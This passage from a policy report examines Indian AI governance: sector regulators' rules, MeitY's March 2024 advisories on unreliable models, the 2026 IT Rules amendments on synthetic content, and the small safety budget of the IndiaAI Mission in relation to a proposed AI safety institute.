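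The critics were right that accreditation was premature. One reason, which they did not stress, is that a laboratory can only test against a standard, and in 2023 few agreed standards existed for AI. For the most capable models, even how to test them was still a research problem. A safety institute does this research, which laboratories need before they can apply the results.

### What sector bodies had issued by 2024

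While TRAI's plan was pending with the government, a few bodies already had documents about AI in their own fields, but only the securities regulator's were binding.

| Issuer | Document | Who was covered | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) | Two circulars, January and May 2019 | Stockbrokers, exchanges, depositories and mutual funds | Yes, but mainly a duty to report |
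| Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) | Ethical guidelines, 2023 | People developing or using AI in health care and medical research | No |
| TEC | Fairness standard | Anyone assessing an AI model for bias | No |
| TEC | Robustness standard, still under consultation in late 2024 | AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure | No |

SEBI's circulars, the oldest and simplest of these rules, required firms to report the AI and machine-learning systems they offered or used. The January circular covered stockbrokers, stock exchanges, the depositories that hold securities electronically, and the firms that give investors access to those depositories. The May circular covered mutual funds and the companies that manage them. SEBI wanted an inventory of these systems to guide its later policies. This was a sensible first step, because a regulator cannot supervise systems it does not know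 about. But a firm could report a badly designed trading algorithm and still comply.

The ICMR's guidelines are much broader but have less force. They set out ten principles for AI in health, including patients' autonomy, safety, privacy, accountability, good data and fair treatment. Another is validity, which is especially important in medicine because a system that reads X-rays well in the hospital where its developers trained it may do worse elsewhere, with older machines or different patients. The ICMR is a research council and does not license hospitals or medical devices. Its principles could guide careful developers, but no one would have to follow them until another body made them compulsory.

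The insurance regulator had offered companies a sandbox since 2019, according to the parliamentary report *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The sandbox was for innovation in general, not a set of AI rules. NASSCOM, the software industry's trade association, published its own guidelines on generative AI in June 2023, which were the kind of self-regulation that TRAI considered insufficient.

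TEC's work was the most technical, and the closest to that of a safety institute. Its fairness standard gives testers a common way to assess whether a model treats groups of people differently, for example by rejecting women's loan applications more often than similar applications from men. TEC also sought comments until 15 December 2024 on a second voluntary standard, for rating robustness, which is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are faulty, unusual or deliberately misleading.

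MeitY was meanwhile funding Nishpaksh, a two-year project under the IndiaAI Mission in which the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi and TEC were to build tools that assess models against the fairness standard. TEC was also a partner in two other projects. The first was to develop machine-learning methods that protect privacy and resist attacks. The second, Track-LLM, was to find and fill gaps in existing methods for testing large language models in the products built on them.

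By the end of 2024, a body under the telecom department was writing tests for AI, and MeitY was funding tools to run them. This cooperation was practical and did not need a new law, but it was limited to fairness, robustness, privacy and the behaviour of finished products. None of these projects was set up to find out whether a model could help someone design a weapon or could itself evade its operators' control.

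### Banking, telecoms and cybersecurity after 2024

In December 2024, the RBI announced a committee on the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence, or FREE-AI. According to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, the RBI committee's task was to develop a framework for the ethical adoption of AI in finance. Its August 2025 report did not bind any bank, but the RBI can turn its advice into directions, which makes the report potentially stronger than NITI Aayog's papers.

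The report's influence has so far been greatest outside banking. Its committee wrote the seven principles for banks, and the government, through MeitY, adapted them for the national guidelines of November 2025. On 30 October 2026, TRAI published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom networks and services, intended to ensure that operators follow the national guidelines consistently, according to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026).

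TRAI's draft is far more specific than the principles behind it. Telecom companies would need board-approved AI policies and would have to classify their AI systems by risk. They would also have to set up AI governance committees, according to Kumar's *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (2026). EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) reports that systems would need approval before use and that incidents of critical or high severity would have to be reported. TRAI has not yet set the deadlines for these reports (Free Press Journal, *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*).

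Operators would also be responsible for AI they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). This would keep them from avoiding responsibility by blaming their suppliers, and give them a reason to demand evidence of testing before they buy.

At an industry event in September 2026, Lahoti had asked whether staff could quickly override a wrong automated decision, and whether a service would continue if the AI behind it failed. He also warned about fraud-detection systems that wrongly flag honest customers. The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to assess risks, keep logs of decisions and test models before deployment.

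It is less clear how binding the result will be. TRAI can make regulations that operators must obey, and has done so on spam since 2018. In March 2026 it proposed further changes to those regulations, partly because the large operators had begun to detect spam with AI, according to Indian Infrastructure's *TRAI releases draft telecom commercial communication preference third amendment regulations 2026* (2026). For AI itself, TRAI has chosen guidelines, which are usually weaker. The draft's title does not settle whether the proposed duties will be "mandatory", as the press called them. The consultation was due to close on 27 November, but in early December TRAI still listed it as open, with an extension letter.

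CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, published guidelines on AI security audits in November 2026 that raise the same question more sharply. They sort systems into four tiers of risk. The requirements for high-risk and critical systems apply equally to all organisations, including small firms and start-ups, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). This is reasonable for security, because attackers target small companies too. But the guidelines do not specify their legal basis, when they apply, or what happens to organisations that ignore them.

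CERT-In could have avoided this uncertainty by using its power to issue binding directions. A cautious company will probably carry out the audits in case CERT-In or a large customer asks for them, but a company short of money has little reason to.

### What this leaves for an institute

An Indian safety institute could be useful without becoming a regulator. The RBI, SEBI and TRAI can already compel the firms they supervise, and the 2025 guidelines left enforcement with such bodies. An institute with modest powers of its own would at best duplicate them, and would have to argue with them about who was in charge, a problem TRAI's proposal also had.

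TEC already writes tests for fairness and robustness, and CERT-In sets out how to audit AI for security, so the institute would not be the only technical body. If it began with its own fairness test, companies would face two official methods that might give different results. The institute would do better to adopt TEC's standard and focus on tests that nobody else in India is writing.

The most useful of these would examine the general-purpose models inside many products. Suppose a mobile operator, a bank and a hospital all buy customer-service software built on the same foreign model. Under TRAI's draft, the operator would be responsible for the software's failures, but could not see how the model was trained and would have few people able to examine it. The bank and the hospital would be in the same position, and each would have to test the model separately or trust the vendor. An institute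 could test it once, in several Indian languages, and give the results to all three and their regulators.

Regulators could help the institute in return. A developer may refuse to cooperate with a body that has no powers, but refusing is harder if the RBI or TRAI expects the developer's customers to buy only tested models. Regulators also receive information that an institute cannot easily collect, such as SEBI's inventory and the incident reports that TRAI wants. To help the institute, they would have to share this information and describe risks in compatible terms. At the moment, a telecom company might have to classify the same system twice, under TRAI's scheme and under CERT-In's four tiers.

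## Existing law and the March 2024 advisories

In 2024, banks and phone companies had regulators that could ask about their use of AI, but companies that offered chatbots to the general public had none. They were subject to general law, mainly the IT Act of 2000 and the IT Rules of 2021, neither of which was written for chatbots. In March 2024, MeitY tried to use this law to make companies ask permission before releasing unreliable AI models. It never specified who would decide whether a model was reliable, and it dropped the demand two weeks later.

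### What the law required of platforms

To keep its safe harbour under section 79 of the IT Act, an intermediary must carry out the "due diligence" duties in the IT Rules. The most important is in Rule 3(1)(b), which lists eleven kinds of prohibited content, including obscene material, impersonation, misinformation and anything that breaks another law. Platforms must tell users not to post such content and make reasonable efforts to stop them from doing so.

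MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), a reply to Parliament dated 9 February 2024, gives the deadlines platforms then faced. They had 36 hours to remove prohibited content after a court order or government notice, and 24 hours after someone complained about a sexual image or deepfake of themselves. They had to resolve other complaints within 72 hours, and users who disagreed with the result could appeal to a committee the government had set up.

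MeitY told Parliament that deepfakes were misinformation "powered by AI", so these rules already covered them. This is mostly right for a deepfake on a social network, since the platform must remove a fake video whether its maker used AI or ordinary editing software. But the duties apply only to content that someone posts, not to how easily a tool produces such videos or what else it can produce.

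The constitutional validity of the rules was also in doubt. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, counted 17 pending court petitions challenging it, and thought the government should be careful about applying the rules at all, let alone extending them to AI. According to Chambers and Partners' *Investing in AI in India*, the Bombay High Court struck down one provision on 20 September 2024, which had let a government unit identify information as fake.

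The other general law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of August 2023, was not yet in force in 2024. It makes "data fiduciaries", the organisations that decide how and why to use personal data, accountable for protecting it, as MeitY told Parliament. This could matter a great deal to a developer that trains a model on personal information, or to a chatbot operator that stores what users confide. But even in force, it would have little to do with a model that gives dangerous advice without using anyone's personal data.

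### Chatbots and the definition of an intermediary

Under section 2(w) of the IT Act, an intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service concerning that record. *Analysis*, a lawyer's commentary on the March advisories (Tripathy, 2024), lists the Act's examples, which include internet providers, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. All of them mainly handle material that comes from other people.

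If a user posts a false accusation against a neighbour on Facebook, the accusation is the user's and Facebook merely stores it. If the user instead asks a chatbot about the neighbour and the chatbot generates the accusation, it is hard to see on whose behalf the chatbot's operator is acting, because the user supplied only the question. If the user then posts the chatbot's answer on Facebook, the ordinary rules apply to Facebook as before, but not to the chatbot's operator.

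Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about what followed from this. Tripathy assumed that ChatGPT was an intermediary and that MeitY's advisories applied to it directly. A consultant wrote in ThePrint's *AI governance a delicate dance between innovation & oversight* that they seemingly did not apply, at least after the minister limited them to large social media companies, because ChatGPT publishes content in response to prompts. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI. The Act's other main category, publisher, did not fit any better.

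Whether an AI company counts as an intermediary matters because the due diligence duties and the legal immunity both depend on that definition. A company outside it would not have to follow the due diligence rules, but it would also have no safe harbour, and a court might treat it as the author of whatever its chatbot wrote. A company inside it would have to police the chatbot's answers as if users had posted them. In either case, the law would not specify how to test the model before release.

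### From deepfakes to Gemini

MeitY's first advisories on AI-generated content were fairly conventional. Sinha writes that in November 2023 it asked large social media companies to take down deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint by the person affected. On 26 December it sent a longer advisory to all intermediaries. They had to remind users at registration and at every login what content was prohibited, warn them of criminal penalties, and identify and remove deepfakes that impersonated people. The advisory also covered advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps.

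Most of this restated the IT Rules in more detail, as advisories normally do. The December advisory also clearly targeted content on platforms, which MeitY could plausibly claim the rules already covered.

A journalist asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were fascist, and the answer outraged the government. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, MeitY's minister of state, said it directly violated the IT Rules and criminal law. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, compared this with the government's reaction to Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched around the same time. Krutrim's answers were full of errors and fabricated information but did not receive the same attention. If the main concern had been untested models, Krutrim would have been at least as good an example.

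On 1 March 2024 MeitY sent out a two-page letter, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). The ministry complained that platforms were neglecting their duties under the IT Rules, and told them to get the government's explicit permission before making an "under-testing / unreliable" AI model available to users on the "Indian Internet". The same clause covered "software(s) or algorithm(s)", so on a literal reading companies might also have needed permission for unreliable software that didn't use AI. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done.

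Start-up founders criticised the advisory, arguing that only large corporations could afford the extra testing and the approval process. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to MyInd's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024).

On 4 March, Chandrasekhar posted two clarifications on X. In the first, he wrote that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups. In the second, he wrote that a platform could be prosecuted if it released an undertested model that caused harm or enabled unlawful content, and he presented asking the government for permission first as a kind of insurance against this. The same day, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, also said the advisory was aimed at large social media companies and was not binding.

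Sinha saw two problems with the insurance argument. No law seemed to allow the government to protect a company from liability this way. And if permission was a benefit, it was unclear why start-ups should be denied it, since they could be sued or prosecuted too.

### The two March texts compared

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, one day before the status reports were due. The table compares the two versions.

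| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Required for under-tested or unreliable models | Dropped |
| Status report to MeitY | Due within 15 days | Dropped |
| Warning label on unreliable models | Required, in addition to permission | Kept, now as the only condition for release |
| Pop-up telling users that the output may be wrong | Suggested | Kept, or an equivalent |
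| Bias, discrimination and threats to elections | Platforms must not permit them | Kept |
| Unlawful content | Content that breaks the IT Rules or the IT Act | Widened to content that breaks any law in force |
| Labels or metadata on possible deepfakes | Should identify the content as synthetic, and its creator or first originator | Kept, and should also identify a user who changes the content |
| Timing | Immediate compliance | Kept |

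MyInd reports that MeitY removed the words "first originator" from the clause on deepfakes, but JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) describes the new clause as an addition to the old duty to identify the originator. Either way, platforms would have to trace individuals. CeRAI noted that technical experts did not think this was always possible, especially if the deepfake's creator had never used the platform.

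The second advisory therefore relaxed the permission requirement but was broader in some respects. It also left out the exemption for start-ups. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) notes that MeitY included none of the ministers' clarifications in the new text, which still addressed all "intermediaries" and "platforms". Small companies therefore had to choose whether to follow an official letter or a minister's posts on X. Tripathy advised all intermediaries to follow the letter until MeitY formally clarified its scope.

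MeitY sent the letter to eight companies or services, which MyInd lists as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube "for Gemini", Twitter, Snapchat, Microsoft and LinkedIn "for OpenAI", and ShareChat. The IT Rules gave MeitY power over large social networks but not clearly over model developers, so it seems to have tried to reach OpenAI through a business partner that owned a social network. A developer without such a partner would not have received the letter.

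### The legal objections and the government's case

The most serious objection was that MeitY had no power to demand permission. The government can make rules under section 87 of the IT Act, but it must notify them formally, which MeitY had not done. BTG Advaya's *India's IT Ministry Issues 'Advisory' On AI Products* (2024) noted that the letter was neither a notification nor a direction under the Act. The consultant in ThePrint argued more broadly that neither the Act nor the IT Rules allowed the government to license any technology. On that view, MeitY would have needed new powers from Parliament before it could require permission.

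The second advisory had a firmer legal basis because it mostly explained duties that intermediaries already had. Tripathy divided its clauses into three groups. Those on unlawful content and on informing users came from Rule 3, so intermediaries had to comply with them anyway. The labels for unreliable models were new but easy to provide, since a short disclaimer would probably be enough. The clauses on bias and metadata were new and onerous, and MeitY had not explained how to comply with them.

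Critics also complained that MeitY had left its main terms undefined. The IT Act and the IT Rules do not define "platform", and Sinha added that "undertested" and "unreliable" had no accepted meaning in the scientific literature either. AZB & Partners expected each company to judge "bias" by its own subjective internal assessment, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both claim to have complied.

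The uncertainty about whether the advisories were binding also had practical effects. Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY's Advisory* collected the views of developers, founders, lawyers and policy analysts. They could not tell whether a company that had never received the first letter still had to send a status report, partly because there was no public source for the advisory.

The government had reasons to act, as a general election was weeks away, deepfakes were spreading, and companies were releasing chatbots that made frequent mistakes. CeRAI criticized both advisories but called the first timely for these reasons. It also saw some value in warning users that they could be suspended or prosecuted for generating unlawful content, because a warning was easy to give and might slow the spread of deepfakes.

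Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, defended the reversal in *India's Nimble AI Approach* as evidence that India could adjust its policy quickly, encouraging innovation while keeping "the hammer" nearby in case it was needed. This is too generous. Withdrawing a bad demand after two weeks is better than enforcing it, but MeitY could have avoided making it by consulting the companies first, since they found the main problems within days. The second text also kept most of the undefined terms.

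Sinha drew a less flattering comparison between the March advisory and the draft National Encryption Policy of 2015. The government withdrew that draft within a month of publishing it and blamed a junior officer for the drafting. The anonymous official cited by Mohanty and Sahu similarly blamed another agency for the March advisory.

### Who would have judged reliability?

MeitY's letter included the signing official's name and an email address, but it did not say where a company should apply for permission, what evidence it should send, or what standard its model had to meet.

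Several critics noticed this at the time:

- Hasgeek asked which regulatory body or channel in the government companies should approach. It also pointed out that there were no standards for testing a model for bias, discrimination or effects on elections.
- The consultant in ThePrint found no parameters for reliability and no indication of which department would oversee the system.
- Tripathy listed what India lacked: a regulatory sandbox, a testing standard, certification and recognised laboratories. Without them, nobody could say when a model had been tested enough.
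- CeRAI made a similar point about the second advisory, which came without technical guidance, evaluation datasets or safety benchmarks. It called for a framework of several agencies that could oversee AI across sectors.

None of them proposed an AI safety institute by name. CeRAI came closest, suggesting that until a permanent framework existed, platforms should report their own test results for independent experts to evaluate.

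The second advisory dropped the permission requirement but still required companies to label under-tested or unreliable models, so someone still needed this expertise to decide which models those were. MeitY had in effect passed the decision to the company, which has an interest in finding its own model reliable. Cautious companies would most likely put a standard disclaimer on everything, and users would then see the same warning on a well-tested model and on one that often makes up answers.

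A safety institute probably would not have made the first advisory workable. The advisory covered far too many systems for a small technical body to examine, and the British institute had refused from the start to certify models as safe. An institute can measure how often a model makes a certain kind of mistake, but whether that is too often for public release is not a purely technical question, because it depends on what people will use the model for and how much risk the government will accept.

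The Gemini affair also shows the danger of asking a government institute whether an answer about the Prime Minister is biased. That is a political question, and the institute would be judging speech about the head of its own government. If such an institute had existed in March 2024, ministers might well have asked it to examine Gemini for political bias before anything else. This is a good reason to give an institute a narrow technical remit and some independence, and to keep it out of decisions about permission.

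The bias clause still left plenty of useful work for an institute. The consultant in ThePrint cited research showing that most Indic languages assign a grammatical gender to nouns, so bias tests designed for English do not transfer directly. Another study found that systems translating from Hindi to English often chose a specific gender where readers would expect a neutral result. A developer that tested its model only in English could miss this problem. An institute could write tests for Hindi, Tamil or Bengali, publish the error rates, and give companies a common way to assess themselves.

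Such tests could have influence without a new law. Tripathy expected intermediaries to pass their duties on to model developers by contract, demanding audits, warranties and compensation if something went wrong. Each pair of companies has to negotiate what counts as an adequate audit. Their contracts could instead cite an institute's published tests, much as builders' contracts cite engineering standards.

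Testing methods were also unsettled abroad. ThePrint's contributor cited the American executive order of October 2023, which required red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses) for certain high-risk models. Andrew Burt, a visiting fellow at Yale Law School, welcomed the requirement but found little clarity about who should be on a red team or how to standardise its work. India was unusual, however, in demanding permission before it had a body to develop a testing method.

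### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

The government later turned part of the advisories into binding law. On 10 February 2026 MeitY notified an amendment to the IT Rules on synthetic content, which took effect on 20 February. DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) notes that MeitY had published a draft for consultation in October 2025. Chambers and Partners' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* reports that this time MeitY also cited its power under section 87 of the IT Act. These steps answered the main procedural complaints of 2024.

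The amendment clarifies that "information" in the rules on unlawful acts includes synthetically generated information, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026). Intermediaries that offer tools for creating or spreading such content must label it prominently. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* also describes requirements on provenance (information about where the content came from) and duties to detect unlawful synthetic content proactively.

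The deadline for removing unlawful content after an official order or notice fell from 36 hours to three. This could help the victim of a deepfake, since a video can reach millions of people in 36 hours. But three hours leaves little time to check whether a video is fake, or whether an order to remove it is lawful. A platform that risks losing its safe harbour by waiting will usually delete content before checking it, including some satire and accurate reporting.

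MeitY's March 2024 advisories asked for labels on synthetic text as well as images and sound, but the amendment's definition covers only audio, visual and audio-visual content, according to LatestLaws' *Rules to Regulate AI Generated Content Notified*. A chatbot's written answer, like the Gemini response that started the dispute, would therefore not need a label. This is sensible, because labels on text are easy to delete and most chatbot users know that a machine is answering. Leaving out text also means that the rules still do not address the reliability of language models.

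In 2024 AZB & Partners warned that people could easily remove watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, and that the technology was less developed for sound and video. If a law requires a permanent label, someone has to test whether the label survives when a user crops a video, compresses it and forwards it on WhatsApp. An AI safety institute could run these tests and publish which methods work.

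### A proposal to make advisories binding

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed a further amendment that would make compliance with advisories a condition of safe harbour. No earlier rule had done this, so platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026).

According to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, the proposed Rule 3(4) would require intermediaries to follow the government's written advisories, guidelines, codes of practice and similar documents about their due diligence, or risk losing their safe harbour. Each document would have to state its legal basis and scope and be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules.

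The Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the Act's rule-making powers did not support this, and that it would give MeitY "uncanalised power", ThePrint reported. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) made the related point that platforms would have to obey a range of executive documents instead of a court order or government notification. MeitY asked for comments by 14 April, according to the notice that the legal website TaxGuru reproduced.

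The letter of 1 March 2024 would probably have failed even under this proposal, because MeitY would have had to name the legal basis for requiring permission, and its critics doubted that one existed. The second advisory would have fared better, since it mostly elaborated on Rule 3. A platform could then have lost its immunity under the advisory's clause on bias, although MeitY had still not explained how to measure bias. If the proposal becomes law, technical guidance will matter more than it did in 2024, because a badly written test could expose a company to prosecution for its users' posts.

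## The IndiaAI Mission and its safety budget

On 7 March 2024, six days after MeitY told companies to ask permission before releasing unreliable AI models, the Cabinet approved Rs 10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) for the IndiaAI Mission. The Mission funds AI but does not regulate it. The safety institute later became part of the Mission, although only 0.2% of the Mission's budget was for safety.

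### The seven pillars

The government wanted the Mission to encourage innovation, create skilled jobs and secure India's "tech sovereignty" (PMINDIA, *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*). Rajeev Chandrasekhar said the money would make India "a force shaping the future of AI" (PIB, *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission*, 2024).

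A body called IndiaAI runs the Mission. It is an "Independent Business Division" of the Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under MeitY. It is not very independent of the ministry, since its chief executive in January 2025, Abhishek Singh, was also an additional secretary there.

In December 2024 MeitY gave Parliament the Mission's five-year budget in a written answer, *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The percentages in the table are calculated from its figures.

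| Pillar | What it pays for | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | At least 10,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, courses and teaching labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
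| Datasets Platform | Access to non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Responsible AI projects, tools and guidelines | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

Compute gets 223 times as much funding as safety, and even overheads and contingency get five times as much. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the neglect of safety, because GPUs cost far more than guidelines, and a government that cared equally about both would still spend far more on chips.

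The absolute amount is more worrying. Rs 20.46 crore over five years is about Rs 4 crore a year, or roughly half a million dollars at 2024 exchange rates. Ten engineers earning Rs 40 lakh (4 million rupees) each would use up a year's budget. The American safety institute, which is small by British standards, had about twenty times that annual amount in 2026. Indian salaries are lower, so the difference in staff could be smaller, but the pillar also has to pay for research projects at universities.

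The small budget fits what the Cabinet originally wanted from the pillar: Indian tools and frameworks, "self-assessment checklists for innovators", and guidelines. The Cabinet's description did not mention an institute or government testing of models, so nobody had budgeted for either.

Public criticism of the budget has focused on issues other than safety. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), Sahdev argued that the Mission should spend less on compute and more on data. Sahdev's reasoning was that governments should ask whether something would happen without public money, and that chips get cheaper every year anyway, while nobody else is likely to collect good data in India's many languages. This underestimates how much start-ups need chips now. But the same reasoning also supports spending more on safety, because a company has some reason to check its own model but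 little reason to pay for a public test that would let customers compare it with rival models.

### The first eight projects

In 2024 the Safe and Trusted AI pillar invited organisations to propose projects, and by December it had selected eight.

| Theme | Who is doing it | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Making generative foundation models forget particular things they have learned |
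| Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Generating artificial data to reduce bias in datasets, and a framework for reducing bias in machine learning |
| Bias mitigation | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reducing bias in health-care systems |
| Explainable AI | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Pune, and Mindgraph Technology | Explainable AI for security that also protects privacy |
| Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and TEC | Robust machine learning that protects privacy |
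| Ethical certification | IIIT Delhi and TEC | Tools for assessing the fairness of a model |
| Algorithm auditing | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for audits in which the public can take part |
| Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and TEC | Track-LLM, on transparency and risk assessment for large language models |

The pillar was one of the faster parts of the Mission, since it is much easier to give research grants to universities than to buy ten thousand chips. In December 2024 MeitY was still consulting on how to finance start-ups and build Indian models, and had only just closed the bidding to supply GPUs.

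Three of the eight projects are mainly about bias. Only two, those on machine unlearning and Track-LLM, are explicitly about the general-purpose models that safety institutes abroad examine. Unlearning could be particularly useful for safety because, although developers mostly want it to remove personal data or copyrighted books without retraining a model from scratch, the same methods might remove knowledge of how to make a weapon. It is hard to show that the knowledge is gone from the model and not just missing from its answers, and a safety institute could test for this.

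TEC's part in three of the projects matters because TEC writes standards. If IIIT Delhi builds a good fairness test, TEC can tell laboratories how to use it, and a regulator or public buyer can then ask for the result. The other five projects have no standards body as a partner. Their work may be equally good, but someone would have to find it and turn it into a procedure that others could follow, which an institute could do at little cost.

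### The second call

IndiaAI published a second call for proposals on 10 December 2024. It was open to Indian universities, research organisations, autonomous bodies, start-ups and companies. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) lists the five themes:

1. Watermarking and labelling
2. Ethical AI frameworks
3. AI risk assessment and management
4. Stress-testing tools
5. Deepfake detection tools

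The first and last of these deal with problems that the March advisories had raised. MeitY had told platforms to label possible deepfakes immediately, and nine months later it was looking for people to build the tools. It would have been better to build the tools first, but the call was still useful because any later labelling law would need them.

Stress testing comes closest to a safety institute's work because it puts a system under conditions in which it might fail. How close depends on the conditions. The theme's title covers both tools that test reliability, such as by feeding blurred X-rays to a hospital's system, and tools that test for dangerous abilities, such as by trying hundreds of ways to get a chatbot to help with a cyberattack.

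Funding projects from both calls would also have strained the budget. If the pillar had supported one project for each new theme and divided its money equally among all thirteen projects, each would have received about Rs 1.6 crore, with nothing left for an institute.

### An institute inside a spending programme

In January 2025, three months after a consultation on the institute's design, MeitY's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that the Mission would house the institute under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. MeitY had apparently already seen the institute as part of the Mission. On 20 December 2024, Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house, asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator, and whether there was a procedure for choosing its members. In its reply, the Rajya Sabha's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), MeitY answered neither question.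 It gave almost the same account of the Mission's progress as in its budget answer that day, and added that it had held a consultation.

MeitY made the arrangement quickly because it did not need a new law. The Cabinet had already approved the money, and IndiaAI could already run competitions and choose partners. TRAI's proposed authority, which did need a new law, had by then been pending for a year and a half.

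It also put the institute close to a large supply of computing power. Testing a big model takes many GPU hours, which the Mission offers at Rs 65 each, according to Telecomlive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026). At that price, 100,000 hours would cost Rs 65 lakh, or about 3% of the pillar's five-year budget. At commercial prices, the same budget would pay for much less testing.

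The Mission has some power over Indian developers because it subsidises their computing. It could require, by contract rather than statute, every company that trains a model on subsidised GPUs to let the institute test the model before release. This would cover a good part of the Indian industry. By early 2026, over 85% of the compute subsidy had gone towards Indian generative models, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank.

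However, Google and OpenAI do not need India's subsidised chips, and a contract with an Indian start-up does not bind them. The institute would have to ask them for access, and they could refuse. These companies make some of the world's most capable models, so the institute would have the least influence over the models most likely to be dangerous.

The second problem is that the money is temporary. The Cabinet approved the Mission for five years, so an institute that depends on it cannot easily promise long-term jobs. People who can test advanced models can usually earn more at the companies that build them, and a short contract makes a government job even less attractive. Foreign institutes may also hesitate to share sensitive methods with a partner that might close in a few years.

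The third is a conflict of interest. MeitY told Parliament in March 2025 that the Mission aims to make India "a global leader in artificial intelligence" (Rajya Sabha, 2025). Its targets for 2025-26 included 20 units to prepare government data, 80 AI labs and funding for 25 start-ups, according to CeRAI's *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget*. By August 2026 the government had also chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

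If the institute tested one of these models and found that it readily explained how to make a dangerous pathogen, it would be reporting to an organisation that helped pay for the model and counts it among its successes. Officials there might well act on the warning, but they would be tempted to delay it or keep it quiet, particularly just before a launch with a minister present. The institute's staff would know this when deciding what to test.

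Britain also put its institute in a department that promotes technology, and the institute still tested leading models. But IndiaAI is funding many of the Indian models, whereas the British government mostly did not fund the models its institute examined.

The arrangement was probably the right choice for 2025, because the alternative was to wait for a law that nobody was writing, but it is less suitable as a permanent solution. MeitY could reduce the conflict of interest without legislation by giving the institute its own budget and a director who does not report to IndiaAI's chief executive, and by committing to publish test results on a fixed schedule. Legal powers and secure long-term funding would be harder to provide.

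### The Mission's money since 2024

The Mission has found it harder to spend money than to get it. For 2024-25 the government first budgeted Rs 552 crore and then cut this to Rs 173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. Takshashila Institution's figures show what happened next:

| Year | Original budget (Rs crore) | Later figure (Rs crore) |
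|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 552 | 19.24 (actual spending) |
| 2025-26 | 2,000 | 800 (revised estimate) |
| 2026-27 | 1,000 | |

In its first year, the whole Mission spent slightly less than it had set aside for safety over five years. Spending was probably low because the bidding for GPUs, its largest expense, closed only in late November 2024. Even if the Mission spends all of this year's budget, its total after three years will be about Rs 1,820 crore, less than a fifth of what the Cabinet approved.

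The safety pillar's small share is therefore hard to explain by a shortage of money. The cut in 2025-26 alone was Rs 1,200 crore, nearly sixty times the pillar's five-year budget. The government could have spent several times as much on safety and still spent less overall than it had planned.

Das and Aryan (2025) reported in *Push for more AI funds* that AI infrastructure and technology firms were nevertheless asking the government to double the Mission's outlay, largely to subsidise more GPUs. A senior official said in September 2025 that MeitY was not considering this.

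Four months later the government's position had changed. On 30 January 2026 Vaishnaw said the first phase would end in five or six months and that an AI Mission 2.0 would follow with much more money (Athrady, 2026, *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*). The Cabinet had approved the Mission for five years, but the minister now planned to finish its first phase after little more than two. This was good news for an institute inside the Mission if the second phase included it, and a reason to worry if it did not.

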